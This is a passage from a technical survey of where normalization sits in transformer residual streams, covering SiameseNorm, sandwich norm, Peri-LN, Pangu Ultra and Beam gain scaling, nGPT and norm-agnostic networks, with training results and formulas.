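|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 12.61 | 12.95 | 11.21 | 10.57 |
| 0.001 | diverged | 11.47 | 10.84 | 10.43 |
| 0.002 | – | diverged | 10.89 | 10.48 |

Only part of the improvement comes from the second stream. The X stream uses HybridNorm, which also normalizes queries, keys and values. At a learning rate of 0.001, HybridNorm alone diverged, but with the same division by √(l + 1) it reached 10.65. The second stream therefore accounts for about half of the 0.41 by which SiameseNorm beat pre-LN. It also made training more robust. HybridNorm failed with only 300 warm-up steps, even with the division, while the two-stream model trained without the division and with no warm-up.

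SiameseNorm's advantage grew with depth. In models with about 390 million parameters, it lowered perplexity by 1.32 with 10 layers and by 2.04 with 80 narrower layers.

The trained model relies mostly on its bounded stream, X. Predictions of the next token from X alone matched the full model's 42.6% of the time, compared with 16.2% for Y alone. Having two streams makes circuit analysis harder because each sublayer's output enters both. The output stays intact in Y but fades in X, and later sublayers read the sum of the two streams.

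### Adding layers during training

Post-LN may also suit models that gain layers during training. In *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained nine-layer students to imitate Qwen3-8B. Some students had all nine layers from the start, while others began with three and grew to six, then nine.

| Training | Pre-LN loss | Post-LN loss |
|---|---|---|
| All layers from the start | 2.7603 | 2.7607 |
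| Grown in three phases | 2.7658 | 2.7330 |

The placements tied in ordinary training, but post-LN was better by 0.033 when the model grew. Growing also involved more training steps. To test whether the extra steps explained the result, Ren and colleagues trained a full-depth post-LN student on the same total number of tokens, and it still reached only 2.7428.

They suspect that new layers learn more easily when the residual stream entering them has a steady size. As the pre-LN student grew, the standard deviation of the tokens' root mean squares after the first three layers rose from 5.81 to 19.98. In the post-LN student, it stayed between 0.07 and 0.19. Most of the pre-LN spread came from document-boundary tokens. Their root mean square rose from 119 to 425, while the root mean square of regular tokens rose from 7.1 to 11.5.

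For pre-LN, these numbers are for the vector that sets the next scale, but for post-LN they are for the stream after normalization. The post-LN student's scales may vary much more.

The evidence for the explanation is suggestive at best. Skipping the last three layers of the grown pre-LN student raised the loss by only 0.02, which fits the idea that they never adapted to their input. But the gap between the two placements stayed the same when the team froze the older layers and trained only the new ones. The new layers still received different gradients under the two placements, so the cause could lie in the backward pass. All the main runs also used a single random seed.

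### Reading a chess network that uses DeepNorm

Most interpretability tools assume a pre-LN model, so *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) had to adapt one to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose neural network uses post-LN with DeepNorm. The network has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Its DeepNorm scaling factor α is 30^(1/4), or about 2.34.

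The logit lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. In a pre-LN model, applying the final normalization and output matrix to the stream at that layer gives the same result as running the rest of the model with every later write set to zero. In a post-LN model, this procedure skips the later normalizations on the main path, whose gains would have changed the stream even without any further writes.

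Sandmann and colleagues therefore run the remaining layers with all writes and biases set to zero. They keep the normalizations, gains and multipliers but recompute the scales. Without the writes, α has no effect because Norm(αx) = Norm(x), so these layers only subtract the mean, apply their gains and restore the length.

Recomputing the scales matters here because the scales from the full run include the later writes and would leave the early stream too short. If all writes were orthogonal to the stream and equally long, only 8% of the embedding's length would remain after 30 sublayers, and the output layers would receive a far shorter vector than in training.

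The adapted lens gives sensible results. When Sandmann and colleagues played the move choices from different layers against one another, playing strength rose from a rating of 351 at the input to 2,268 for the full network, with slower gains in the middle layers.

The lens also revealed thousands of chess puzzles that the network solved at an intermediate layer but got wrong in its final answer. In 63% of them, the solution still ranked first after the last attention block, so the last MLP block replaced it. When the researchers steered the network away from its tendency to choose safe moves, it solved 72% of these puzzles. They could not determine whether post-LN contributes to this behavior, because no pre-LN version of Leela exists for comparison.

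To divide the final stream among its sources, an analyst has to follow each write through every later normalization. For the embedding, Sandmann and colleagues give the factor as

α³⁰ · (product of all 30 gains) / (product of all 30 scales)

where the gains multiply entry by entry. A write from halfway through the network picks up only the factors that come after it.

In pre-LN, the scale can't change which earlier component contributes most to a sublayer's input, but in post-LN, an older write has passed through more normalizations than a recent one, so their relative size depends on all the scales in between. An analyst can still find the direction in which one head affects another from the weights alone, by combining the gains and the mean subtraction with the weight matrices. Ranking heads from different layers also requires the scales for a particular token, unless those scales are nearly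 constant.

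## How sandwich norm and Peri-LN limit what each sublayer adds

Post-LN bounds the stream by rescaling all of it after every addition. Sandwich norm leaves the running sum alone and normalizes each sublayer's output before adding it:

x_new = x + Norm(F(Norm(x)))

Sandwich norm and Peri-LN normalize each sublayer's input, as pre-LN does, and also normalize its output before adding it to the residual stream. Normalizing the output discards its original length, so the length of the vector added depends on the learned gain. The stream can still grow, but each sublayer can add only a vector of limited length, and what an early sublayer adds still reaches the last layer unchanged.

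### An answer to numerical overflow

Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021) introduced sandwich norm in *CogView* for a 48-layer, 4-billion-parameter model that generates images from text. They trained it mostly in a 16-bit number format whose largest value is 65,504. An ordinary pre-LN transformer of this size failed within 1,000 training steps because its values exceeded that limit.

The overflow always occurred in the final LayerNorm or in the attention scores. In deep layers, values could reach 10,000 to 100,000. To compute the variance, LayerNorm squares each entry's distance from the mean, and a distance of only 256 already gives 65,536.

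Ding and colleagues trace the large values to a feedback loop. In this model, LayerNorm gives every vector a norm of √2560, or about 50. If a few entries are much larger than the rest, they still have values of 10 to 100 after normalization. The sublayer magnifies them and adds them back to the stream, where they dominate the next layer's input even more. Normalizing the sublayer's output interrupts the loop by shrinking the magnified values before they reach the stream.

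In a 64-layer toy network trained at learning rates high enough to cause overflow, the residual stream overflowed without sandwich norm. With sandwich norm alone, the attention scores overflowed instead, and training continued only when those scores were also rescaled before the softmax. Output normalization therefore protects the stream from overflow, but not the calculations inside a sublayer.

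With both changes, the full model and a larger one with 8.3 billion parameters trained stably. Sandwich norm had a negligible effect on how fast a 500-million-parameter test model learned. Ding and colleagues found overflow less of a problem in models trained only on language. They suspect that mixing text and images made it worse, since the two kinds of token differed in size in some layers.

### From Gemma 2 to Peri-LN

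Large language models adopted the design three years later. Google's first *Gemma* models (2024) normalized only each sublayer's input. *Gemma 2* (2024) also normalized the output, using RMSNorm for both, to stabilize training.

Kim and colleagues named the arrangement Peri-LN, from the prefix "peri-", meaning "around". Their version also normalizes the embedding before the first layer, which lowered the loss slightly and helped smaller models most. A likely benefit is that the embedding starts with about the same norm as the first sublayer outputs, which would otherwise dominate a short embedding.

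### What OLMo 2's sublayers read

Kim and colleagues also count OLMo 2 as a Peri-LN model, as do Kan and colleagues. But the model's own report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), gives a different update:

h = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x))

OLMo 2 normalizes the output of each attention and MLP sublayer instead of its input, so each sublayer receives the unnormalized residual stream, whose norm can differ between layers and tokens.

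OLMo 2 also normalizes queries and keys. This removes the effect of the stream's norm from the attention pattern but not from the values, so it doesn't fully replace normalizing the attention block's input, although Kim and colleagues argue that it does the same job. Suppose a head attends equally to two tokens, and one token's stream vector is twice as long as the other's. Its value vector is then twice as long as it would be if its stream had the other token's norm, which increases its share of the head's output. Output normalization resets the length of the attention block's total output but can't correct the tokens' relative contributions.

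The MLP block handles one token at a time, so normalizing its output removes much of the effect of the stream's norm. If the MLP uses ReLU and has no biases, the effect disappears entirely, because doubling the input only doubles the output, which the normalization cancels. OLMo 2 uses a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, so the stream's norm can still change the direction of what the MLP adds, especially when the activation function's inputs are small.

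Kim and colleagues found that the OLMo 2 arrangement performed about as well as full Peri-LN, which was slightly better at the two smaller of three model sizes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that output normalization and QK-normalization together reduced a measure of sudden gradient jumps from 0.108 to 0.069, compared with pre-LN.

### How fast the stream can grow

Both arrangements put the same limit on growth, because it depends only on output normalization. RMSNorm first gives the sublayer's output a root mean square of 1, then multiplies each entry by its gain. If g is the largest gain in the model (ignoring signs), no write can have a root mean square above g. A sum of vectors can't be longer than their combined lengths, so after n sublayers

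RMS(xₙ) ≤ RMS(x₀) + n · g

The norm is √d times the root mean square, so it grows at most linearly with depth. The variance can't exceed the square of the right-hand side, so it grows at most quadratically.

Kan and colleagues prove a version of this limit for LayerNorm, whose bias can increase the norm of what a sublayer adds. In a model with D layers of two sublayers each, the average absolute value of the residual stream's entries grows from start to finish by at most 2D times the sum of the largest gain and the largest bias.

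Kim and colleagues instead describe the variance as growing roughly linearly:

Var(x_new) ≈ Var(x) + v

Here v is the variance of a write, which is assumed to be nearly constant. The formula leaves out the dot product between the stream and the write, so it holds only if the two are uncorrelated. The table shows how much this omission matters when the stream and every write have a root mean square of 1.

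| Angle between each write and the stream | Variance after 64 sublayers | After 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees (orthogonal) | 65 | 129 |
| 84 degrees (cosine of 0.1) | 163 | 444 |
| 0 degrees (same direction) | 4,225 | 16,641 |

Variance should grow linearly with depth if the writes are uncorrelated, and quadratically in the worst case. Even a small positive correlation eventually makes the growth quadratic, because the dot product between the stream and each new write grows with the stream's norm, while the write's own contribution stays the same.

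Output normalization also sets a minimum size for each write. With every gain at 1, each write has a norm of exactly √d, even when the sublayer has nothing useful to add for a token. A pre-LN sublayer can write almost nothing for such a token. A related drawback is that the length of an attention block's output may carry information that normalization removes, as Figliolia and Millidge (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*.

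### How Peri-LN trains

Kim and colleagues compared post-LN, pre-LN and Peri-LN in models with 24 or 32 layers. They trained each on 30 billion tokens with five random seeds. They used a learning rate of 0.002, the best for pre-LN, for both pre-LN and Peri-LN, but post-LN needed a lower rate.

| Parameters | Post-LN loss | Pre-LN loss | Peri-LN loss | Pre-LN runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
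| 400 million | 7.46 | 3.43 | 3.34 | 2 of 5 |
| 1.5 billion | 5.38 | 3.29 | 3.18 | 0 of 5 |
| 3.2 billion | 4.43 | 3.20 | 3.11 | 3 of 5 |

No Peri-LN run diverged. The post-LN results are poor evidence about post-LN in general, because a loss of 7.46 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,700, far worse than small post-LN models reached in other studies.

Part of Peri-LN's advantage over pre-LN is that it trains more reliably. Kim and colleagues also tested the models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They left diverged runs out of the averages, so the pre-LN average at 3.2 billion parameters comes from only two runs, which scored 57.9 and 55.5. The five Peri-LN runs at that size all scored between 58.3 and 58.9. At every size, the best pre-LN run came within one point of the Peri-LN average, although the averages differed by two to three points.

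Kan and colleagues found little difference in quality between runs that trained successfully. They trained GPT-2 models on about 9 billion tokens with settings tuned for pre-LN. Peri-LN had a loss of 2.91 at 774 million parameters and 2.89 at 1.5 billion, both 0.01 higher than pre-LN. Peri-LN was again more stable, though. In five short runs of the smallest GPT-2, pre-LN diverged once with weight decay and three times without it, while Peri-LN never diverged.

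The stability probably comes from the backward pass. Suppose h is the vector of activations inside an MLP block and a is the block's output. In a simplified pre-LN model, the gradient for the block's last weight matrix grows in proportion to ‖h‖, so very large activations produce very large updates. Kim and colleagues prove that with output normalization and a single gain γ, this gradient is at most

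4γ√d · ‖h‖ / ‖a‖

If h doubles, a doubles too (ignoring the bias), and the limit stays the same. Kan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the gradient that passes through a sublayer to earlier layers.

Kim and colleagues measured the variance of the residual stream on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text at several points in training. The variance fluctuated moderately in the Peri-LN model, stayed nearly constant in the post-LN model, and grew exponentially in the pre-LN model.

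They also fixed the output gains at 1, which makes the bound strict because every sublayer then adds a vector of the same length. In models with 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, this version still had fewer gradient spikes and a lower loss than pre-LN. Learned gains did only slightly better, so strictly limiting what each sublayer adds does little harm at these sizes.

Fixing the gains weakened the deeper layers' contribution to the residual stream. This is expected, since outputs of constant norm change the stream's direction less as its norm grows.

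### What learned gains can undo

The bound's main weakness is that an ordinary Peri-LN model learns its gains. Every trained model has some largest gain, so the bound always holds, but it doesn't limit how large that gain can become. Kan and colleagues take the set of allowed writes as given in their analysis of training, although every update to a gain changes that set.

The gains can also rise with depth. For every sublayer to add a vector orthogonal to the stream with 30% of the stream's norm, a model with 64 sublayers would need a gain about 15 times as large in the last sublayer as in the first. The stream's norm would then grow exponentially with depth while staying below the linear bound for the largest gain.

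Output normalization may remove one limit on the residual stream's growth. It cancels the overall scale of the sublayer's output matrix, so weight decay on that matrix no longer limits the size of what the sublayer adds. Only the gain does, and training setups often exempt gains from weight decay. Figliolia and Millidge argue that later layers can then add larger outputs to keep their influence, which makes the stream grow faster and weakens gradients in early layers. They do not measure this effect for sandwich norm, but use the argument to motivate their own design, which stores the stream's length separately from its direction.

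Kim and colleagues observed that the gains in their 400-million-parameter model started near 1 and drifted apart with depth, but they trained it on only 30 billion tokens, which is few by current standards. In *Pangu Ultra*, Pangu Team (2025) tracked the gains of Huawei's 135-billion-parameter model over 7 trillion tokens. The output gains were larger in deeper layers, as one would expect if later layers must add larger vectors to have a noticeable effect on the residual stream. Yet all the gains shrank on average during training, which Pangu Team attributes to weight decay. Developers can therefore keep the gains from growing without limit by changing how they train the model, without changing its architecture.

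### Large values in Gemma and OLMo

Gemma 3's activations are very large despite its output normalization. Daniel and Michael Han (2025), in *Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3*, reported that activations in the models from 1 to 27 billion parameters exceed the same 16-bit limit that led Ding and colleagues to introduce sandwich norm. On older graphics cards that support only the 16-bit format with this limit, activations and gradients became infinite during fine-tuning. The Hans' software library works around this by storing activations in bfloat16, another 16-bit format with less precision but a much larger range.

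They don't specify whether the overflow occurs in the stream or inside a sublayer. This matters because output normalization would shrink a huge value inside a sublayer before it reached the stream. The gradual build-up that Owen and colleagues saw over many layers suggests that the large values are in the stream.

If so, the gains must be very large. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and 5,376 entries per token, so one sublayer can change a single entry by at most √5376 (about 73) times that entry's gain. Even if all 124 sublayers put their entire output into the same entry, they would add at most about 9,100 times the largest gain. The survey of maximum activations mentioned earlier found a value of 696,320 in this model. For the stream to reach that value, the largest gain would have to be at least about 77, and far larger if the sublayers' outputs were less concentrated.

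The first token's large norm also suggests that gains are uneven. Gahtan and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 12B it peaks at layer 7 of 48, at 11 times the norm of other tokens. With equal gains in every sublayer, and ignoring the embedding, 16 sublayer outputs in the same direction would add up to a vector only four times as long as the sum of 16 orthogonal ones. A ratio of 11 would require other tokens' outputs to cancel one another, or the first token's output to fall on entries with large gains. The group's small Gemma-style model reached a ratio of only 1.48 after a short training run, so the difference probably takes longer training or a larger model to develop.

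Gemma 3 12B's ratio is still far below the 203 that the same team measured in Mistral 7B, a pre-LN model. Output normalization appears to make norms more even across tokens without keeping the values small.

The evidence on OLMo is more favorable but less direct. OLMo 2 7B has no massive activations. The mismatch between raw head outputs and the residual stream in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also implies that output normalization shrank attention outputs to roughly a third of their raw size at the places examined.

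### Smaller gains for deeper models

Even if each write has a modest length, a very deep model adds up many of them. Pangu Team suspected that this accumulation could destabilize training in their 94-layer model, and reduced the starting gains according to depth:

attention gain = 0.283 / √L

MLP gain = 0.432 / √L

Here L is the number of layers. The constants are the standard deviations of the two blocks' raw outputs at the start of training. With 94 layers, the gains start at about 0.03 and 0.045.

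The square root makes the total growth independent of depth if the writes are orthogonal. Each layer then adds (0.283² + 0.432²)/L to the variance, so all L layers add 0.27. Pangu Ultra's embeddings start with a variance of 0.25, so the norm rises by 44% from the first layer to the last. If every gain started at 1, the 188 writes would add 188 to the variance, and the final norm would be 27 times that of the embeddings. In the worst case, where all writes point the same way, the norm grows with the square root of L instead of with L, as it would if the gains were 1.

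Each sublayer normalizes its input, so the smaller norm alone can't explain the benefit. The reduced gains also increase the embedding's share of that input. At the start of training, the embedding makes up about 48% of the final stream's squared norm with the reduced gains, compared with about 0.1% with gains of 1. Smaller gains also prevent any single sublayer from changing the stream's direction much in the first steps.

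Pangu Team tested the scaling separately in a 94-layer model with 1.6 billion parameters. The training loss still spiked with ordinary sandwich norm, but fell smoothly and ended lower with the reduced starting gains. Limiting each write was therefore not enough to stabilize training at this depth, whereas Kim and colleagues' models, which had at most a third as many layers, trained stably with ordinary gains.

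They also compared the full method with pre-LN in a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. The full method raised the average score from 0.42 to 0.45 on a set of English tests and from 0.52 to 0.54 on Chinese tests. The 135-billion-parameter model, which also used smaller initial weights, had no loss spikes in 13.2 trillion tokens of training.

Pangu Ultra still has activations of around 1,000 in the raw outputs of its attention and MLP blocks in early layers. Pangu Team measured these before output normalization, which limits how much each block can add to the residual stream. Each token's vector has 12,288 entries, so with the initial gains, an attention block can change an entry by at most about 3 and an MLP block by at most about 5, however large the raw output is.

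Kan and colleagues tried a simpler version that multiplies what each sublayer adds by 0.1, regardless of depth. The norm can still grow linearly, but at a tenth of the rate for the same normalization gains. The scaled Peri-LN models had the lowest loss at all three GPT-2 sizes, though they improved on ordinary Peri-LN by only about 0.02. Scaling pre-LN the same way greatly helped the smallest model, which had trained badly without it, but made almost no difference to the two larger ones.

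A model with learned gains can undo this factor by making its gains ten times as large. But optimizers such as Adam change each parameter by a similar amount per step, so the write's length changes about ten times more slowly than it would without the factor. The factor therefore acts partly as a lower learning rate for the length of the writes.

### Beam's division by the square root of depth

A recent model rescales the stream as well as the writes. Reflection Team (2026), in *Beam Model Technical Report*, describe an open model with 501 billion parameters, of which each token uses 23 billion. Beam combines sandwich norm with QK-normalization and starts its output gains at 1/√L, which is 0.14 for its 52 layers. It then divides the running sum by the square root of the number of vectors in it:

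xₙ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / √n

Here hₜ is the output of sublayer t after normalization. The model doesn't have to store the whole sum, because it can compute each new stream from the previous one:

xₙ = √((n − 1)/n) · xₙ₋₁ + hₙ / √n

At n = 1, this would multiply the previous stream by zero, so the embedding presumably counts as the first vector in the sum.

If n vectors are orthogonal and each has a root mean square of c, their sum has a root mean square of c√n. Dividing the sum by √n brings this back to c, so the stream has the same norm at every depth. For example, four orthogonal vectors with a root mean square of 1 add up to a vector with a root mean square of 2, and dividing by √4 returns it to 1.

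In practice, the writes need not be orthogonal. If they all point in the same direction, their sum grows as n and the divided stream grows as √n, so the norm could increase about tenfold over Beam's 104 sublayers. With the initial gains of 0.14, this worst case gives a root mean square of only about 1.4. However, Beam's developers exempt the gains from weight decay, so the gains can grow during training and raise this limit.

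Post-LN also divides the stream, but by a number it computes for each token. Beam divides every token's stream by the same number, which depends only on the sublayer's position. Multiplying xₙ by √n recovers the exact running sum. All the writes shrink together, so an early write keeps its size relative to later ones.

The division also leaves every sublayer's input unchanged, because RMSNorm gives the same result for x and x/√n, apart from the effect of the small constant ε. Reflection Team use this to show that the method can replace an ordinary residual connection without further changes. The unchanged inputs also mean that, with the same weights and exact arithmetic, Beam computes the same function and receives the same gradients as it would without the division. The benefit of the division is numerical, because it keeps the stored values in a smaller range. It can't give late layers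 more influence or make the relative sizes of the tokens' streams more even.

As a further precaution, Beam's developers keep the stream in a 32-bit format. They also found large outliers in the raw output of the attention blocks, even with QK-normalization, and added a learned gate to each head to suppress them. In early layers, the small initial gains can instead make the stream's norm quite low, but Reflection Team report that this did not interfere with learning.

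## Fully normalized transformers, which hold the stream at a fixed length

A fully normalized transformer fixes the length of both the residual stream and each write to it. Sandwich norm limits only the writes, so the stream can still grow, while post-LN resets the stream's length but allows writes of any length. Because neither vector in a fully normalized update can be unusually long, the number that normalization divides by stays in a narrower range than in post-LN.

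Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, describe the best-known design of this kind, which they developed at the chip company NVIDIA.

### How nGPT works

nGPT contains no LayerNorm or RMSNorm. It uses a simpler operation, Norm(x) = x/‖x‖, which gives a vector a norm of 1 instead of √d and has no gain.

After every training step, the training program also rescales the weights so that each token's embedding and each vector that makes up the attention and MLP matrices has norm 1. The stream has norm 1 too, so when a sublayer multiplies it by one of these matrices, each entry of the result is a cosine between −1 and 1.

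A token's stream starts as its embedding. Each sublayer reads the stream directly, since there is nothing left to normalize at the input. For an attention block, the update is

h_A = Norm(Attention(h))

h_new = Norm(h + a ⊙ (h_A − h))

Here a is a learned vector of non-negative step sizes, one for each entry of the stream. MLP blocks have their own step sizes. If every step size is 0.25, the new stream is three quarters of the old stream plus one quarter of the block's normalized output, rescaled to norm 1. For example, if the stream is (1, 0) and the normalized output is (0, 1), the mixture is (0.75, 0.25), which has norm 0.79, so the new stream is (0.95, 0.32).

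The old stream and the output both lie on a sphere of radius 1. The update moves the stream in a straight line through the inside of the sphere, and normalization then returns it to the surface. Loshchilov and colleagues also tried moving along the surface, which made each training step 10% slower and gave about the same accuracy.

Cosines are too small for several parts of a transformer, so nGPT has to enlarge them again:

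- **Attention scores.** nGPT uses QK-normalization with a learned scaling vector. It also multiplies the scores by √d_h, whereas an ordinary transformer divides by it, because the dot product of two random unit vectors with d_h entries has a variance of only 1/d_h.
- **MLP blocks.** In a stream with 1,024 entries, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.025. The activation function is almost a straight line for inputs that small, so nGPT multiplies them by √1024 = 32 and by a learned factor.
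- **Logits.** With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and logits between −1 and 1, no token could get a probability above 0.02%. nGPT therefore multiplies each logit by a learned logit scale, one for each token in the vocabulary.

In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the logit scales averaged 61 after training. At a scale of 61, a token whose cosine with the stream is 0.2 gets a probability of 86% if every other token's cosine is zero.

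### The scale of the update

Suppose all step sizes in a sublayer equal a single number a, and let t be the angle between the stream and the sublayer's normalized output. Both have norm 1, so the update divides by

scale = √((1 − a)² + a² + 2a(1 − a) cos t)

This is 1 if the output points in the same direction as the stream and less than 1 otherwise. The table gives the scale for nGPT's initial step size, 0.05, and for the average step sizes that Loshchilov and colleagues found in two trained models.

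| Step size | Where it occurs | Same direction | cos t = 0.5 | Orthogonal | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | all sublayers before training | 1 | 0.976 | 0.951 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | attention, 36 layers | 1 | 0.917 | 0.825 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | attention, 24 layers | 1 | 0.901 | 0.791 | 0.50 |
| 0.32 | MLP, 36 layers | 1 | 0.885 | 0.752 | 0.36 |
| 0.37 | MLP, 24 layers | 1 | 0.876 | 0.731 | 0.26 |

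For angles up to 90 degrees, the scale stays between 0.951 and 1 before training, and between 0.73 and 1 at the largest average step size. Training widens the range because the learned steps are four to seven times as large as the initial ones. Outputs that point against the stream widen it further. In post-LN, a write with the same length as the stream can produce any scale from 0 to 2, and a longer write can push it above 2.

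The actual step sizes differ from entry to entry, so the scale also depends on which entries of the stream are large. A single learned step size per sublayer would make the formula exact, and using one raised the loss by only 0.22%.

The same calculation shows how quickly old contributions fade. If the output is orthogonal to the stream, each update shrinks the old stream to (1 − a)/scale of its length. With the initial step size, 94% of the embedding remains after 48 sublayers. With the average learned step sizes, 0.8% remains at the end of the 24-layer model and 0.9% at the end of the 36-layer model. Both figures are far above the 0.000006% calculated for post-LN with equally long writes, but below the 4% for DeepNorm.

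The two models end up with nearly the same fraction because the deeper one takes smaller steps. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (Shigida, Hanin and Gromov, 2026) reports the same tendency in nGPT models with 8 to 128 layers. The average step size after training fell roughly in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For small steps, the fading depends mainly on the sum of the squared step sizes, which stays about constant under this scaling. However, step sizes varied widely between entries and between layers, so the average is a poor estimate for any particular sublayer.

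nGPT also has other scales. Norm(Attention(h)) divides by the length of the block's raw output, which can be short if the attended values cancel one another, and each query and key has its own scale. The design removes only the scale at the input of each sublayer, which is always 1.

If outputs were always orthogonal to the stream, the update's scale would depend only on a, so a constant could replace it. A small deviation from orthogonality would do little harm. With a = 0.25 and a cosine of 0.1 between the output and the stream, dividing by the constant 0.791 would make the new stream 3% too long. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* explores an approximately normalized design of this kind, called anGPT. It keeps nGPT's learned step sizes and logit scale but normalizes the weight matrices along different dimensions. Like nGPT, it has no RMSNorm before the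 output matrix, because the stream already has about the right length.

### How much faster nGPT trains

In the first experiments, from 2024, Loshchilov and colleagues trained nGPT and ordinary pre-LN models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on web text and counted the tokens each design needed to reach the same loss. nGPT needed about 4 times fewer when the training texts were 1,000 tokens long, 10 times fewer at 4,000 and 20 times fewer at 8,000. Its training steps took 80% longer at 4,000 tokens and 60% longer at 8,000, so training to the same loss was about 5.6 and 12.5 times faster. The researchers tuned the learning rate for both designs. nGPT needed neither weight decay nor warm-up.

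It is unclear how much of this came from the fixed length of the stream, since normalizing the weights may matter as much. In the ordinary models, many attention matrices were nearly rank-deficient, a problem that was much weaker in nGPT. Rescaling the ordinary models' weight vectors after training reduced the problem, but not to nGPT's level.

nGPT's best learning rate also depended on the size of the model, which makes it harder to scale up. Shigida and colleagues found that the best rate for a narrow model was wrong for a wide one, and that the best rate changed with the number of training tokens. Depth caused fewer problems. Their modified version, νGPT, adjusts the learning rates for width and training length, so that a rate tuned on a small model also works on a larger one. It performed as well as a carefully tuned nGPT or slightly better.

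*Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, August 2026) reports results for larger models. These are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. They combine attention with Mamba-2, a type of layer that processes text with a running memory. The table shows the loss on held-out text for four of the six model sizes.

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary model | nGPT |
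|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 88 billion | 1.644 | 1.588 |
| 4 billion | 215 billion | 1.433 | 1.393 |
| 14 billion | 560 billion | 1.283 | 1.249 |
| 30 billion | 1 trillion | 1.211 | 1.175 |

At 30 billion parameters, nGPT reached the ordinary model's final loss with about half as many tokens, and training took about 6% longer per token. The saving in tokens was much smaller than the 20-fold saving reported in 2024, even though the training texts were again about 8,000 tokens long. The new baseline was a modern design with its own recommended settings, the training data was better, and Mamba-2 layers replaced some of the attention layers. Any of these changes could have reduced nGPT's advantage.

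Even the factor of two isn't due to the architecture alone, because the nGPT models were also trained with a different optimizer, a different learning rate schedule and several other changes to the training procedure. Loshchilov and Ginsburg tested one change to the optimizer separately, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and found that it accounted for a 15–20% reduction in tokens. They did not try to test every component.

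### Carrying length and direction separately

nGPT discards the stream's length after every update. Figliolia and Millidge propose a design that keeps it but hides it from the sublayers. Their norm-agnostic network, NAG, stores each token's stream as a direction vector r, whose norm is always √d, and a single number ρ. The full stream would be ρr. Sublayers read only r.

Each update has four steps:

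1. The sublayer computes an output from r and subtracts the mean of its entries.
2. The model removes the part of this output that points along r, which leaves a vector orthogonal to r.
3. It rescales that vector to norm √d and multiplies it by α · m. Here α is a learned number for the sublayer, and m is a gate between 0 and 1 that the model computes from r.
4. It adds the result to r, divides the sum by √(1 + α²m²) to restore the norm to √d, and multiplies ρ by the same number.

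The two vectors in the sum are orthogonal and have norms of √d and αm√d, so by Pythagoras's theorem the norm grows by a factor of √(1 + α²m²). If αm is 0.3, the stream turns by 17 degrees and its norm grows by 4.4%. The norm would grow about fivefold over 36 such updates.

Figliolia and Millidge added step 2 because a simpler version failed. That version multiplied each sublayer's output by ρ and added it to the full stream. Early in training, the outputs pointed largely along the stream r, and a component along r lengthens the stream without turning it. Every sublayer therefore lengthened the stream by some factor. These factors multiplied through the network, and gradients in the late layers could become many orders of magnitude larger than in the early ones.

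The motivation for hiding the norm is that a pre-LN sublayer's input doesn't include it, yet the norm affects how far the sublayer's write turns the stream. To measure how much this matters, Figliolia and Millidge sorted the streams of ordinary models into 32,000 groups with similar directions. Within a group, the 10th percentile of the norms was 19–28% below the group's average, and the 90th was 21–30% above it. Tokens in the same group would receive nearly the same write, but it would turn those with smaller norms much further. In NAG, the turn depends only on α and the gate.

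NAG had a lower training loss than pre-LN at all five depths tested, and the difference was largest in the deepest models. These were mixture-of-experts models with 900 million parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens. The deeper models were narrower, to keep the number of parameters about the same. The table shows accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text.

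| Layers | Entries per token | Pre-LN | NAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1,408 | 50.8% | 51.7% |
| 22 | 1,280 | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| 28 | 1,120 | 51.4% | 53.3% |
| 34 | 1,024 | 51.6% | 53.0% |
| 40 | 928 | 51.5% | 53.4% |

NAG also won at every depth on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, while the results on five other tests were mixed.

In the 18-layer model, the norm was about 120 times lower with NAG than with pre-LN. This difference alone is weak evidence of how well the model uses its layers, since NAG's sublayers would compute the same thing if ρ were 120 times larger. How much the stream turns is better evidence. In NAG, the average turn per layer was about the same throughout the network, so the total turn grew roughly in proportion to depth. In the pre-LN models, the total leveled off as depth increased, which fits the earlier evidence that late pre-LN layers barely turn the stream.

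NAG also weakened attention sinks. In the 22-layer pre-LN model, most layers placed a large share of their attention on the first token, whereas the NAG model spread its attention more evenly. Figliolia and Millidge suggest that the gate is responsible, because it can suppress an attention block when its output isn't useful. As described earlier, gates on the attention heads also removed most sinks in an ordinary pre-LN model, so the fixed length of r may contribute little to this effect. The gate could also explain part of NAG's lower loss, since the pre-LN models didn't have one.

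The gate can also be used to skip sublayers. It depends only on r, so before running a sublayer, the model can calculate how far it could turn the stream, and skip it if the turn would be small. Models that skipped about 20–25% of the sublayer computation, and used the saved computation to train on more tokens, matched full-depth models trained with the same total computation.

### What a fixed length discards

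In a pre-LN model, later writes change the direction of a token's stream less when its norm is large, which helps preserve what the stream already contains. The norm can also affect the confidence of the prediction. If a late write points in a direction that has no effect through the output matrix, it still increases the norm, so the final normalization divides by a larger number. This shrinks all the logits and makes the prediction less confident. Some neurons, called confidence neurons, work this way.

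In nGPT, a token's residual stream cannot become harder to change by growing longer, but a sublayer can still leave it unchanged by producing an output that points in the same direction.

The model can still express uncertainty through angles. In the earlier example, a cosine of 0.2 and a logit scale of 61 gave a token a probability of 86%. If the stream turns toward a direction matching no token in the vocabulary, and the cosine falls to 0.1, the probability drops to about 1%. Each token in the vocabulary has a logit scale that is the same in every context, so the scale sets the model's general confidence but can't lower it in a particular context.

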